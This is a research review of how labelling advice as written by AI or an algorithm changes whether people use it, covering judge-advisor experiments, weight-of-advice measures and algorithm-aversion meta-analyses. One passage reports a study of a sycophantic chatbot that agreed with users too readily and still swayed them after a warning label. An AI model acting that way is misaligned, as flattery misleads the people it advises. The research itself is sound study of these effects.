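# How disclosing AI authorship changes whether people act on advice

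## How is the effect of an AI label on advice measured?

An AI label is a statement, shown with a piece of advice, that an AI wrote the advice or helped to write it. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024), a review of about 120 articles, uses "advice" to mean forward-looking communication with a real or apparent intent to guide what another person does about a decision. Researchers in psychology, management and computer science study how AI labels affect readers. The European Union's AI Act requires those who deploy AI-generated content to label it, and two bills in the US Congress in 2023 proposed similar duties, as Gallegos, Shani and colleagues note in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025).

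Experimenters randomly assign hundreds of people to read the same advice with or without a notice that an AI wrote it, then compare the average outcomes of the two groups. The difference between the averages is called the disclosure effect. Comparing only two people wouldn't isolate this effect. Suppose both read a recommendation to put a third of their savings into bonds, but only one copy has the AI label. If the person who saw the label buys fewer bonds, the label may be the cause, but so may other differences between the two readers.

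The size of that gap depends on which outcome the experimenter records, because a reader might rate the labelled paragraph as less trustworthy and still buy the bonds. Uptake is the degree to which a person acts on advice, as opposed to rating it well. To measure it, a researcher needs to know what people would have done without the advice, and psychologists have a standard way of finding out.

### The judge-advisor experiment

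In a judge-advisor experiment, a participant (the "judge") first makes an estimate alone, say of the distance between two cities. The experimenter then shows the participant an adviser's estimate. The participant may revise the first answer or leave it as it was, and sometimes earns a bonus for accuracy. Sniezek and Buckley introduced the format in 1995, and the adviser can be a person, a group or an algorithm. Researchers like numerical questions because they allow a graded measure:

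weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight a participant gives to advice is the distance they move toward it divided by the distance between their first guess and the advice. Someone who first guesses 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 48 has moved 8 out of a possible 20, which gives a weight of 0.4. Staying at 40 gives a weight of 0, and adopting 60 gives a weight of 1. To study an AI label, the experimenter shows two groups the same advice, tells only one group that it came from an AI, and compares the groups' mean weights.

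Current AI research uses the same steps with other kinds of answers. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence in it, saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and then predicted again. Because a yes-or-no answer can't move partway toward the advice, researchers have to look at whether people switch and how their confidence changes.

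The formula gives no weight when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero, even though the participant may have gained a good deal from hearing a second opinion agree. Advice that is merely close can produce extreme weights. With a first estimate of 59 and advice of 60, a final answer of 62 yields a weight of 3. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) examined near advice. In its first experiment, 27 students each estimated 60 distances between European capitals and saw advice that lay between 5 and 75 percent away from their own answer. When the advice was nearest, students kept their first estimate about 80 percent of the time, which the formula counts as ignoring the advice, yet they also became more confident in that estimate. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* raises the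 same objection to any measure based on a single best guess, and proposes tracking the probabilities that a person assigns to all the possible answers.

People also overshoot the advice or move away from it. In the first example, a final answer of 66 gives a weight of 1.3, and one of 36 gives −0.2. Schultze and colleagues report that such cases make up less than 5 percent of the total. Like many other researchers, they change weights above 1 to 1 and weights below 0 to 0. This is a problem for research on labels, because it treats someone who sees the word "AI" and moves away from the advice the same as someone who ignores it.

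Averaging hides much more than trimming does. If ten people each move 40 percent of the way toward the advice, the mean weight is 0.4. It is also 0.4 if five people move 80 percent of the way and five do not move at all. The second case is closer to how people behave. Soll and Larrick (2009) observed that people tend to either choose one of the two estimates or average them. Himmelstein (2022) reported in *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice* that participants revised their forecasts only about half of the time. It also seems to matter whether people have their own opinion at stake. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining other people's estimates.

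*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) provides the best summary of typical weights. It pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants and found a mean weight of 0.39, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.42. Averaging two independent estimates usually reduces error, which would support a weight near 0.5, so people generally give their own estimates too much weight. The true mean may be even lower than 0.39, because the pattern of results suggests that some studies with low weights were never published, and because researchers often record moves away from the advice as zero, which raises the mean.

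What participants knew about the adviser made the clearest difference. They moved 32 percent of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37 percent when the description was neutral and 48 percent when the adviser sounded good. Age, gender and national culture had no detectable influence. An AI label also describes an adviser, so it would probably lower the weight given to advice by readers who think AI is bad at the task and raise it among those who think AI is good at it. The difference of 16 percentage points between the worst and best descriptions roughly indicates how much a label could plausibly change that weight.

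The type of question matters about as much. With a neutral adviser, people moved 35 percent of the way toward the advice on questions that have a definite answer and 55 percent on subjective or uncertain ones, so two label studies that ask different types of question can report very different weights even if the label has no effect. The meta-analysis is a weak guide to whether people also respond to the actual quality of the advice, because Bailey and colleagues could code accuracy for only 35 percent of the effects. *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* points out that most judge-advisor research comes from Western countries.

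### Whether to move, and how far

If a mean of 0.39 mixes people who ignore advice with people who follow it closely, a label could lower that mean by making more people ignore the advice or by making those who use it change their answers less. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) separated these possibilities in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, a study of more than 1,100 crowdworkers, 436 of them in the main comparison. The tasks, each with two possible answers, were to identify the period of a painting, identify the US city in a photograph, judge whether an online post was sarcastic, and judge whether a person with given census details earned at least $50,000.

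Participants answered on a slider that ran from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other, saw advice, and could then move the slider again. One group saw the advice beside an icon of a person and the other beside an icon of a computer. The advice for both groups came from the average answers of about 50 earlier human participants, with some random shifts added, and everyone read that the source was 80 percent accurate. The researchers called a participant "activated" on a question if they moved the slider by at least 3.5 percent of its width after seeing the advice.

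| Task | Activated, human icon | Activated, AI icon | Source that participants thought better at the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 46.0% | 52.3% | AI |
| Cities | 48.2% | 54.5% | AI |
| Sarcasm | 39.8% | 34.0% | Human |
| Income | 41.8% | 47.5% | AI |

In every task, the icon made a difference of about six points in how often people changed their answers. They changed them more often when the icon showed the source they believed was better at the task. Among people who changed their answer, the weight given to the advice did not differ significantly between the two icons. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore propose that people first decide whether to use the advice at all (activation) and then decide how far to move toward it (integration), and that the source of the advice affects only the first decision.

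A mean weight cannot show whether a label changed how many people moved toward the advice or how much weight those people gave it, because the mean is roughly the share of people who move multiplied by their average weight. If the people who moved in the painting task gave the advice a weight of 0.8 under either icon, the means would be 0.37 for the human and 0.42 for the AI. Someone who saw only the means might conclude that everybody had trusted the AI slightly more, even though the only difference was that more people moved.

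The evidence that prior belief drives the first step is weaker than the evidence for the two steps themselves. When the researchers repeated the painting task and described the advice as 65 or 95 percent accurate, the link between belief and activation was near zero in one group and negative in the other. They also tested 37 dermatologists, who decided from a photograph whether to biopsy a skin lesion. The doctors changed their answers about as often for an AI (29.7 percent) as for a human (29.8 percent). The sample was small, and the researchers concede that an unknown human adviser is a poor stand-in for the trusted colleague a doctor would normally ask.

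### Ratings, intentions, choices and behaviour

Moving a slider is behaviour, though a limited kind with little at stake. Many studies of AI labels instead ask readers to rate how accurate, trustworthy or helpful the advice seems. Others ask readers whether they would follow the advice, pass it on or come back for more, which measures intentions.

A label can change people's ratings of an AI and their stated intentions without changing how much it influences them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real interpersonal dilemma over eight turns with a sycophantic chatbot, meaning one that agreed with them too readily. An explicit warning about the sycophancy lowered their trust in the system and their stated likelihood of using it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but it did not reduce the chatbot's influence.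 Gallegos and colleagues cite earlier work in which ratings of a political message's quality poorly predicted its persuasiveness, so they measured people's support for a policy both before and after they read about it.

People's choice of adviser is a poor predictor of what they do with the advice, even though choosing looks closer to behaviour because it commits them to something. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023), people forecasting world events preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but these preferences were unrelated to how much the advice persuaded them. Persuasion depended mainly on how far the advice lay from their own view and how confident the adviser was. In *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025), participants had to pick an adviser before they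 saw any advice. They tended to pick a hybrid of human and algorithm when they could, but they revised their forecasts by similar amounts whichever source they had picked.

One likely reason is that people choosing between sources can compare them, whereas a person who reads one labelled paragraph has nothing to compare it with. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, suspect that this difference in method explains why studies disagree on whether feedback about accuracy turns people toward algorithms or away from them. The usual terms do not distinguish choosing advice from using it. "Algorithm aversion" means choosing or using advice less because an algorithm produced it, and "algorithm appreciation" means choosing or using it more.

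The most demanding measure is what people do when their actions have real consequences, such as whether a patient takes the drug or an employee works differently the next week. Most people mean this kind of behavior when they ask about uptake. It is also the hardest outcome to attribute to the label, because so much else happens between receiving the advice and acting on it.

### What the comparison group sees

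In a false-label design, everyone reads identical content and only the named author varies. The icon experiment used this design, since humans had produced all the advice in the four lay tasks and the computer icon was false. Because the content is identical and people are randomly assigned to a label, any systematic difference between the groups comes from the label. The design's weakness is that people may not believe the label.

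Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy and labeled it as the work of an expert AI model, labeled it as the work of a human policy expert, or gave it no label. Of the participants shown the AI label, 94.6 percent believed it, compared with 89.3 percent of those shown the human label, which was false. Excluding participants who doubted their label increased the human label's persuasive advantage from 1.04 to 1.82 points on a 100-point scale, but the difference was still not statistically significant. Because more people doubted the human label, excluding doubters may also mean that the randomly assigned groups are no longer comparable.

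The labels in both experiments also indicated the quality of the advice. Both named authors in that experiment were described as "expert", and both icons in the slider experiment came with a promise of 80 percent accuracy. Keeping apparent quality equal is a sensible way to isolate the effect of authorship. But an ordinary AI label doesn't indicate quality, and apparent quality had the largest effect on people in the meta-analysis.

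Comparing an AI label with a human label gives the sharpest contrast in what people believe about the author, but most proposed disclosure laws would not produce that contrast because human writers would not have to label anything. Gallegos and colleagues therefore argue that, for policy questions, it is better to compare AI text truthfully labeled as AI with the same text unlabeled.

Readers of unlabelled text still form beliefs about who wrote it. In that experiment's no-label group, 39 percent thought a human had written the message, 31 percent thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. For nearly a third of readers, the label would have confirmed what they already thought. Suppose that believing an AI wrote the advice lowers uptake by 10 points, and that unsure readers respond as if a human wrote it. A label that raises the share of readers who believe an AI wrote it from 31 to about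 95 percent would then lower the group's average uptake by only 6.4 points. That is the relevant figure for a legislator considering a labelling rule. A psychologist studying how people feel about AI advice would need the 10-point effect, which a comparison with an unlabelled group understates by more than a third.

Writing style can also reveal who wrote the advice. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), participants could tell expert from AI advice by the writing alone. Another result from *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* is that a plain notice that the system was an AI changed none of the ratings compared with a chat that had no notice. Participants in the live chat may have already worked out that they were talking to an AI, or they may have been indifferent to AI authorship. A null result like this doesn't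 show which explanation is correct.

Some newer experiments combine several comparisons. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) describes one that presents financial advice in three styles (AI, expert and online community) to three groups of readers. One group sees correct labels, one sees no labels and one sees wrong labels. The wrong labels rotate between tasks, so each style appears under both incorrect labels. The group without labels shows how readers respond to style alone, and the group with wrong labels shows whether style or label has more influence when the two conflict.

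### Separating the author from the label

When a firm replaces its human advisers with an AI, both the content of the advice and its label change. Comparing honestly labelled human advice with honestly labelled AI advice cannot separate the effects of these two changes. If both kinds of advice do equally well, the AI's advice may be no better and the label may do no harm, or the AI's advice may be much better and the label may cancel the gain.

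A two-by-two design can tell these cases apart. Researchers assign each participant at random to advice from a human or an AI and, independently, to a label that names a human or an AI. Here are invented figures for the share of people in each of the four groups who follow the advice:

| | Label names a human | Label names an AI |
|---|---|---|
| A human wrote the advice | 50% | 46% |
| An AI wrote the advice | 58% | 52% |

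Each column compares human and AI advice under the same label. AI advice scores 8 points higher under the human label and 6 points higher under the AI label. The average, a gain of 7 points, is the deployment effect, the change from replacing human content with the AI's. Each row compares the same advice under different labels. The AI label lowers the score by 4 points for human advice and 6 points for AI advice. The average, a loss of 5 points, is the disclosure effect. When both labels are true, AI advice (bottom right) scores 2 points higher than human advice (top left), which is the 7-point gain minus the 5-point loss.

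Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021) named the two effects in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* and used the design in a field experiment on feedback to employees. The effects can also oppose each other in emotional support. *AI can help people feel heard* reports that AI-written messages made recipients feel more heard than human-written ones did, but an AI label reduced the benefit.

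In the invented table, the label hurts AI advice more than human advice. When the rows differ like this, the average disclosure effect describes neither. The bottom row is the relevant one for a disclosure rule, since only AI-written text would carry the label. In half the cells, researchers must also misstate who wrote the advice, which is easier to justify in a short online experiment than in a clinic. Both effects also go out of date. A deployment effect compares one AI system with one set of human advisers, so it becomes outdated as systems improve. A disclosure effect depends on what the public thinks of AI at the time, and Gallegos and colleagues warn that theirs reflects Americans in 2024.

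## Do people use a forecast less when they know that an algorithm made it?

People generally don't use a forecast less when they know that an algorithm made it, as long as they receive it as advice that they can adjust. In most experiments that presented the same forecast as either a person's or an algorithm's, people gave the algorithm's version equal or greater weight. People are much less willing to rely on an algorithm once they have watched it make mistakes and must choose between its forecasts and a person's.

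*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) traces the idea that people distrust algorithms to the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book reported that statistical formulas predicted better than human experts and that the experts were sceptical of this finding. Similar anecdotes circulated for years and the idea became received wisdom, but decades passed before anyone tested it in an experiment.

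In one of the early tests, Önkal and colleagues (2009) gave people identical stock price forecasts, attributed either to an expert or to a statistical method. People gave more weight to the forecasts attributed to the expert. The forecasts were the same, so the label must have caused the difference. Because the human label named an expert, the result may only show that people think highly of experts, not that they distrust statistics.

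### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) examined how people react to an algorithm's track record. In the first experiment, 361 people in a university laboratory played the part of admissions officers. They predicted how MBA students had ranked among their classmates, using details from real applications, such as test scores and interview quality. A statistical model used the same details to make its own predictions.

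The researchers split people into four groups. The first made 15 practice forecasts and learned how accurate each one was. The second saw the model's 15 forecasts and their accuracy, the third did both, and the fourth, a control group, did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's in a final round of ten, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

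People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than people in all five experiments. People's forecasts had 15 to 29 percent more error than the model's for the MBA students, and 90 to 97 percent more in a second task, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on themselves.

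Of the 741 people who saw both records, 610 saw the model do better. Even those 610 chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four experiments that allow this comparison.

The participants' beliefs complicate the usual interpretation of this result, that people judge algorithms unfairly. After the first experiment, the researchers asked participants how often the model's forecasts and their own were within five percentiles of the correct answer. The actual rates can be calculated from the average bonuses that the model and the participants would have earned, which were $1.78 and $1.38 out of a possible $10.

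| Forecasts within five percentiles | Estimate by people who had seen neither record | Estimate by people who had seen both | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's | 47% | 37% | 18% |
| The participant's own | 37% | 32% | 14% |

People at first greatly overestimated the model's accuracy, and watching it brought their estimate closer to the truth, so it was reasonable for them to lose confidence in it. They also overestimated their own accuracy, and experience corrected that error less. Even after seeing both records, they still thought on average that the model was more accurate than they were.

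Across the experiments, most people who had watched the model perform still bet on the human, as did most of those who said they were equally confident in both. When asked exploratory questions in the later experiments, participants said that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. They may therefore have expected to correct their own errors but thought the model would keep making the same ones.

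Pride in one's own work can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, 354 people each saw what one earlier participant had seen, which for some was no record at all, and then chose between that stranger's forecasts and the model's. As before, seeing the model perform made people less likely to choose it. Overall, though, they chose the model over a stranger more often than the earlier participants had chosen it over themselves. This comparison is only suggestive because it is between two separate experiments.

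Everyone knew that the forecasts came from a model, and the researchers varied only what people had seen of its performance, so none of this measures the effect of disclosure. Logg and colleagues complain that later writers still cite the paper as proof that people distrust algorithms in general.

### A small amount of control

In those experiments, anyone who chose the model had to accept all of its forecasts, including any that looked obviously wrong. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, suspected that this requirement partly explained people's reluctance to use the model. They asked 288 people to predict how 20 high-school students had scored on a mathematics test, and told everyone that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

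When people could not change the model's forecasts, 32 percent chose to use it. The share was 76 percent among people who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 percent among those who could overrule the model on half of the students. Both of these groups also forecast more accurately than the group without control, because fewer of them relied on their own much worse guesses.

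A second experiment, with 816 people recruited online, tested how much control people needed over a model's forecasts to choose it. When they couldn't change the forecasts, 47 percent chose the model. That rose to 71 percent when they could move each forecast by up to 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68 percent when the limit was 2. An adjustment of two percentiles barely affects a forecast that is typically off by 17.5, and people with that limit moved the forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average.

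In a third experiment, with 818 people, those who had been free to modify the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process. They were also more likely to think the model was better at forecasting than they were, and to choose an algorithm again for later forecasts.

A supplementary experiment suggests that people want control over forecasts from humans as well as from algorithms. People preferred to use the forecasts of an earlier participant, who was not an expert, when they could modify them. They seem to dislike committing themselves to any source that they expect to be wrong some of the time.

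This matters for AI labels because people don't usually have to choose between following advice completely and not using it at all. A manager who reads a sales forecast can raise it a little or ignore it. In one condition of the first experiment, people saw the model's forecasts and could use them however they liked. Their answers were 8 percentiles from the model's on average, compared with 19 for people in the all-or-nothing condition who made their own forecasts without seeing the model's. Reluctance to hand over a decision is therefore a poor guide to how far someone will move toward a forecast they can see.

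### Labels that increase the weight of a forecast

Logg and colleagues measured that movement directly, using the judge-advisor experiment. The advice they gave was the average of many earlier participants' answers. Because averaging is a simple algorithm, they could truthfully attribute the same number to other people or to an algorithm.

| What participants estimated | Participants | Weight, human label | Weight, algorithm label |
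|---|---|---|---|
| A person's weight, from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| A song's place in next week's chart | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How much one stranger would like another as a date | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| A person's weight again, with one other participant as the human adviser | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

People gave the advice more weight every time it was labeled as coming from an algorithm, even when the subject was romantic attraction, where one might expect them to trust human intuition. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers predicted that people would give the algorithm 14 percentage points less weight than the human advisers, but people gave it roughly 14 points more.

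The word "algorithm" may have led people to rely more on the advice by suggesting quality. Someone who knows nothing about either source could sensibly assume that an algorithm is more accurate than a crowd of strangers from an online survey. To set a standard for how much weight people ought to give the advice, Logg and colleagues told 671 people where it came from. The source was either one person chosen at random from a pool of 314 or an algorithm that drew on the estimates of all 314.

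Someone seeking accuracy should move halfway toward the single stranger's estimate, a weight of 0.5, and adopt the algorithm's estimate outright, a weight of 1. The actual weights were 0.24 for the stranger and 0.34 for the algorithm. People gave the algorithm's advice more weight than the stranger's, but fell further short of the weight it deserved. "Algorithm appreciation" in these experiments therefore means that people discount an algorithm's advice less than other people's, though they can still ignore much of its useful advice.

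People's preference for algorithms was weaker when the alternative was their own judgment. Logg and colleagues used the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues and asked 403 people whose forecast should determine their bonus, without showing any track records. Participants chose the algorithm over another participant's forecast 88 percent of the time, but over their own only 66 percent of the time.

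Professional forecasters were another exception. Logg and colleagues recruited 70 people who worked on national security, mostly for the US government, and compared them with 301 members of the public. Both groups estimated the weight of the person in the photograph and the probability of three events, such as Britain formally beginning to leave the European Union before July 2017. The public relied more on advice labelled as algorithmic than on advice labelled as human, while the professionals relied little on either. The two groups forecast about equally well when the advice was labelled as human, but the public did better when it was labelled as algorithmic.

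Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals were less accurate because they ignored the algorithm. That's plausible, but the evidence comes from only three events, and the advice for one of them was poor. The advised probability of Western sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016 was 12 percent, and the sanctions came on December 29. The experiment is better evidence that professionals resist advice of every kind than that they particularly resist advice from algorithms.

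### Why the founding results are compatible

| Experiment | Had people seen the algorithm's errors? | Human alternative | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Önkal and colleagues | Not part of the comparison | An expert | Adjusted their own forecast | More weight for the human |
| Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) | Yes, in some groups | Themselves or a stranger | Chose one source | Algorithm chosen less after errors |
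| Dietvorst and colleagues (2016) | No, but they knew its average error | Themselves | Chose one source | Algorithm chosen far more when adjustable |
| Logg and colleagues, first experiments | No | Other participants | Adjusted their own estimate | More weight for the algorithm |
| Logg and colleagues, airline task | No | Themselves or a stranger | Chose one source | Algorithm preferred, less strongly against oneself |

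Logg and colleagues point out that their findings agree with the 2015 experiments where the two overlap. In those earlier experiments, participants who had not yet seen the model make errors either preferred it to human judgment or were indifferent. They became less willing to use the model after they saw it err.

Errors may not be enough to produce aversion, though. In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues (2026) tried to create it in two preregistered experiments, with plans fixed in advance. They gave everyone identical advice, varied only the adviser's label, and provided feedback showing that the algorithm was good but imperfect. People discounted the advice less when they believed that it came from an algorithm, contrary to the 2015 account, under which the feedback should have turned them against it.

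The most likely reason for the conflict is that Darrah and colleagues let people adjust their estimates, whereas participants in the 2015 study had to choose one source. Having to choose can turn a slight doubt into complete rejection. Someone who thinks their own forecasts are a little better than the model's will choose their own, and the model will have no influence. If the same person received the model's forecast as advice, they might sensibly move their estimate 45 percent of the way toward it.

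Harvey and De Baets tested this difference in method within one kind of task. In earlier studies, feedback had turned people away from algorithms when they forecast from a set of clues, as in the MBA task, but toward algorithms when they extended a series of past values, such as monthly sales. In most experiments with clues, people had chosen a source, while in those with past values they had taken advice. When Harvey and De Baets had people choose a source in the past-values task too, the results no longer contradicted those from tasks with clues.

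It also matters which human source the algorithm is compared with. Önkal and colleagues compared a statistical method with an expert and found that people favoured the expert. Logg and colleagues compared an algorithm with ordinary participants and found that people favoured the algorithm. In three further studies by Himmelstein, people revised their forecasts to a similar extent whether the advice was labelled as coming from a human expert, an algorithm or a combination of the two. Replacing a respected analyst's name with "algorithm" is a different treatment from replacing "48 people", but these experiments also differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from them how much of the disagreement is due to the expert.

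People's confidence in their own forecasts also affects whether they use an algorithm's. One of the 2015 experiments paid some participants for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easy target. They became more confident in their own forecasts, while their confidence in the model stayed about the same, and they chose the model less often than people with stricter targets. People may therefore reject an algorithm without distrusting it.

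### Preferences and combined advice

The preferences that people reported to Himmelstein and Budescu didn't predict how far the advice moved them, which suggests that surveys of people's opinions of algorithms can't replace most experiments on how they use forecasts. In the second of their two studies, people preferred a hybrid of human and algorithmic advice to either source alone, for both politics and economics, but the hybrid was no more persuasive.

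Darrah and colleagues set out to show that combining human and algorithmic advice could reduce algorithm aversion. They described the combination in several ways, but people never gave it more weight than they gave the algorithm alone. People discounted advice less when they believed that an algorithm had at least partly produced it.

In the experiments in *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation*, having a hybrid adviser available didn't make people's forecasts more accurate. But people who had to pay for advice asked for it more selectively and gained more accuracy when they did ask. How people get a forecast may therefore matter more than how its source is labelled.

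### Stating how accurate the forecaster is

A label can also show how often the forecaster is right. This ought to help, since people in the 2015 experiments knew little about the model's real accuracy, and an overall record puts a single conspicuous error in proportion. Harvey and De Baets found that guidance showing the accuracy of algorithmic and human forecasts could eliminate the effect of feedback on people's choices.

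But an accuracy figure also shows that the adviser makes errors, and people may hold errors against a machine more than against a person. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla varied whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm, whether the advice came with a high but imperfect accuracy rate, and the kind of business decision. Stating the rate increased reliance on human advisers more than on algorithms, particularly in decisions about what a firm reports, where people feel more pressure to justify their judgment to others.

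The airline experiments suggest why a good accuracy figure might disappoint people. Those who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right. It ranked 6 exactly right, while the participants managed about 2. A truthful label reading "exactly right 12 percent of the time" would have fallen well short of what people expected, even though the model was far better than the participants. An accuracy figure is probably most useful when it comes with the human figure for the same task.

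The 2016 experiments don't show how much such a figure helps, because every participant read the same one. Most researchers on this topic also assume that greater use is the goal. Daschner and Obermaier object in *Do We Use Relatively Bad (Algorithmic) Advice?* that researchers looking for ways to increase the use of algorithms have largely ignored the risk that people will follow poor advice.

### More accurate forecasters

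The models in the original experiments were simple. The one for airline passengers used five facts about each state, such as its population rank and number of major airports. In the MBA task, the model's forecasts correlated 0.53 with the students' actual results, compared with 0.16 for the participants' forecasts. With models like these, someone had to choose the variables and supply past data for each new problem. AI systems now answer open-ended questions about world politics as well as human forecasters, and sometimes better.

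People may not ignore a forecast less when it is more accurate, even though ignoring it then leads to larger errors. In the airline task that Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015, people made nearly twice as much error as the model, but seeing the model's errors still made them less willing to use it. The researchers assumed that a large enough advantage in accuracy would overcome this aversion.

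Even a better forecaster may appear to make mistakes often enough for people to notice. Suppose an AI gives ten unrelated events an 80 percent chance each, and these probabilities are exactly right. On average, two of the events won't happen. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent, so nearly nine in ten users would see at least one apparent mistake even though the forecasts were correct. If they then had to choose between the AI and their own judgment, the results from 2015 suggest that many would choose their own.

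The effect of a label naming a language model is less clear. The experiments above called the machine an algorithm or a statistical model, and Darrah and colleagues, who isolated the label most recently, also used "algorithm". When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people to define that word, 42 percent described mathematics, equations or calculation, and another 26 percent described a step-by-step procedure. Those associations suit a numerical forecast, but someone who reads "written by AI" may think of a chatbot, with different strengths and faults. Harvey and De Baets found that researchers' labels influenced whether people chose algorithmic or human forecasts, so the extra weight that people gave to "an algorithm" in 2019 may not carry over to a forecast labelled as a chatbot's.

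## Why do some studies find distrust of AI advice and others a preference for it?

Studies disagree largely because they compare different things. People tend to prefer a human's advice when the human is an expert, when the AI would make the decision for them, or when they think the AI is worse at the task. Otherwise, this preference usually weakens and sometimes reverses. Several teams have now pooled hundreds of experiments, so we can check the explanations proposed in single studies.

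In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) list five explanations for distrust of algorithms. People want to stay in control, object morally or emotionally to judgment by a machine, believe some experts have knowledge that no algorithm has, don't know why algorithms perform well, and forgive a person's error more readily than an algorithm's. Different reasons probably apply to different tasks. Someone might plan their own holiday because they enjoy it, but object to an algorithm that sets bail because it seems morally wrong. Sunstein and Gaffe add that aversion is clearly a mistake only when the algorithm performs better than people. If nobody knows which is better, preferring the human may be sensible.

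### Perceived capability and personal treatment

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, propose that people's preference depends mainly on whether they believe AI is more capable than a human at the task and whether they believe the task calls for personal treatment. Their capability-personalization framework predicts that people favour AI only when they think it is more capable and personal treatment is unnecessary. Forecasting a product's sales meets both conditions, but diagnosing skin cancer may not, because patients may want someone to consider their particular case even if the AI is more accurate than a doctor.

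The team pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They expressed each result as Cohen's *d*, which is the average response to AI minus the average response to a human, divided by the standard deviation. A positive *d* means people responded more favourably to AI. Raters then assessed how capable AI seemed at each task and how much personal treatment the task needed, according to a summary from MIT Sloan, the business school of one of the researchers.

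Where both conditions held, people favoured AI (*d* = 0.27, 95 percent confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Otherwise, they favoured humans (*d* = −0.50, interval −0.63 to −0.37). This means that a randomly chosen person who judged an AI would respond more favourably than a randomly chosen person who judged a human about 58 percent of the time in the first case and about 36 percent in the second.

In their supplement, Qin and colleagues report the four possible combinations separately. They repeated the analysis without eight outliers, and again with the tasks divided at the median ratings:

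| How coders rated the task | Average *d*, without outliers | Average *d*, divided at the median |
|---|---|---|
| AI more capable, personal treatment unnecessary | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| AI more capable, personal treatment necessary | −0.43 | −0.36 |
| AI less capable, personal treatment necessary | −0.36 | −0.40 |
| AI less capable, personal treatment unnecessary | −0.47 | −0.70 |

The signs match the prediction in both columns, even when the researchers drop the studies of below-median quality. But aversion isn't strongest where people have both reasons to avoid AI, though one might expect it to be. Qin and colleagues reply that the framework predicts only where people will favour AI, not that having both concerns makes aversion stronger.

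Half of the framework, that people prefer the source they think is better, is close to a truism. The claim about personal treatment is more informative, but its cleanest test, in the second row, uses only 27 effect sizes after outliers are removed. The analysis also uses coders' ratings as a proxy for what participants believed, sometimes many years before the coding.

Results vary widely even among similar tasks. When AI seems more capable and personal treatment seems unnecessary, four out of five new studies should find an effect between −0.14 and 0.67 (the 80 percent prediction interval). A new study could therefore find mild aversion, a negative value, without contradicting the framework.

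### Objective tasks and uniqueness neglect

An older explanation is that trust depends on the type of task. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) argues that people trust algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, meaning they depend on opinion or intuition rather than measurable facts. This could explain why someone would accept an algorithm's stock forecast but not its choice of a partner. The dating experiment by Logg and colleagues doesn't fit this explanation well, because people there gave more weight to an algorithm's estimate than to other people's.

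Pooled data give little support to the idea that the type of task explains the conflicting findings. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants and found an average *d* of −0.21. The average was −0.19 for objective tasks and −0.26 for subjective ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Qin and colleagues had 13 coders rate how much logical reasoning and how much emotion each of 93 decision contexts involved. Neither rating helped predict where people would favour AI. When the researchers sorted tasks by emotion and by whether AI seemed capable, only perceived capability made much difference. If AI seemed capable, the average *d* was 0.07 for unemotional tasks and 0.18 for emotional ones; if it didn't, the averages were −0.53 and −0.50. People may therefore avoid AI for subjective or emotional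 tasks mainly when they doubt it can do them well.

These comparisons don't refute Castelo and colleagues, though. A meta-analysis of this kind compares dating with stock-picking, which differ in many ways besides objectivity. Describing a single task as more or less objective might still change how people respond.

*Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni et al., 2019) explains distrust by "uniqueness neglect", the belief that a machine ignores what is particular to oneself. A patient can accept that an AI diagnoses most people correctly and still think her own case is unusual, so a label stating the AI's average accuracy wouldn't address her worry.

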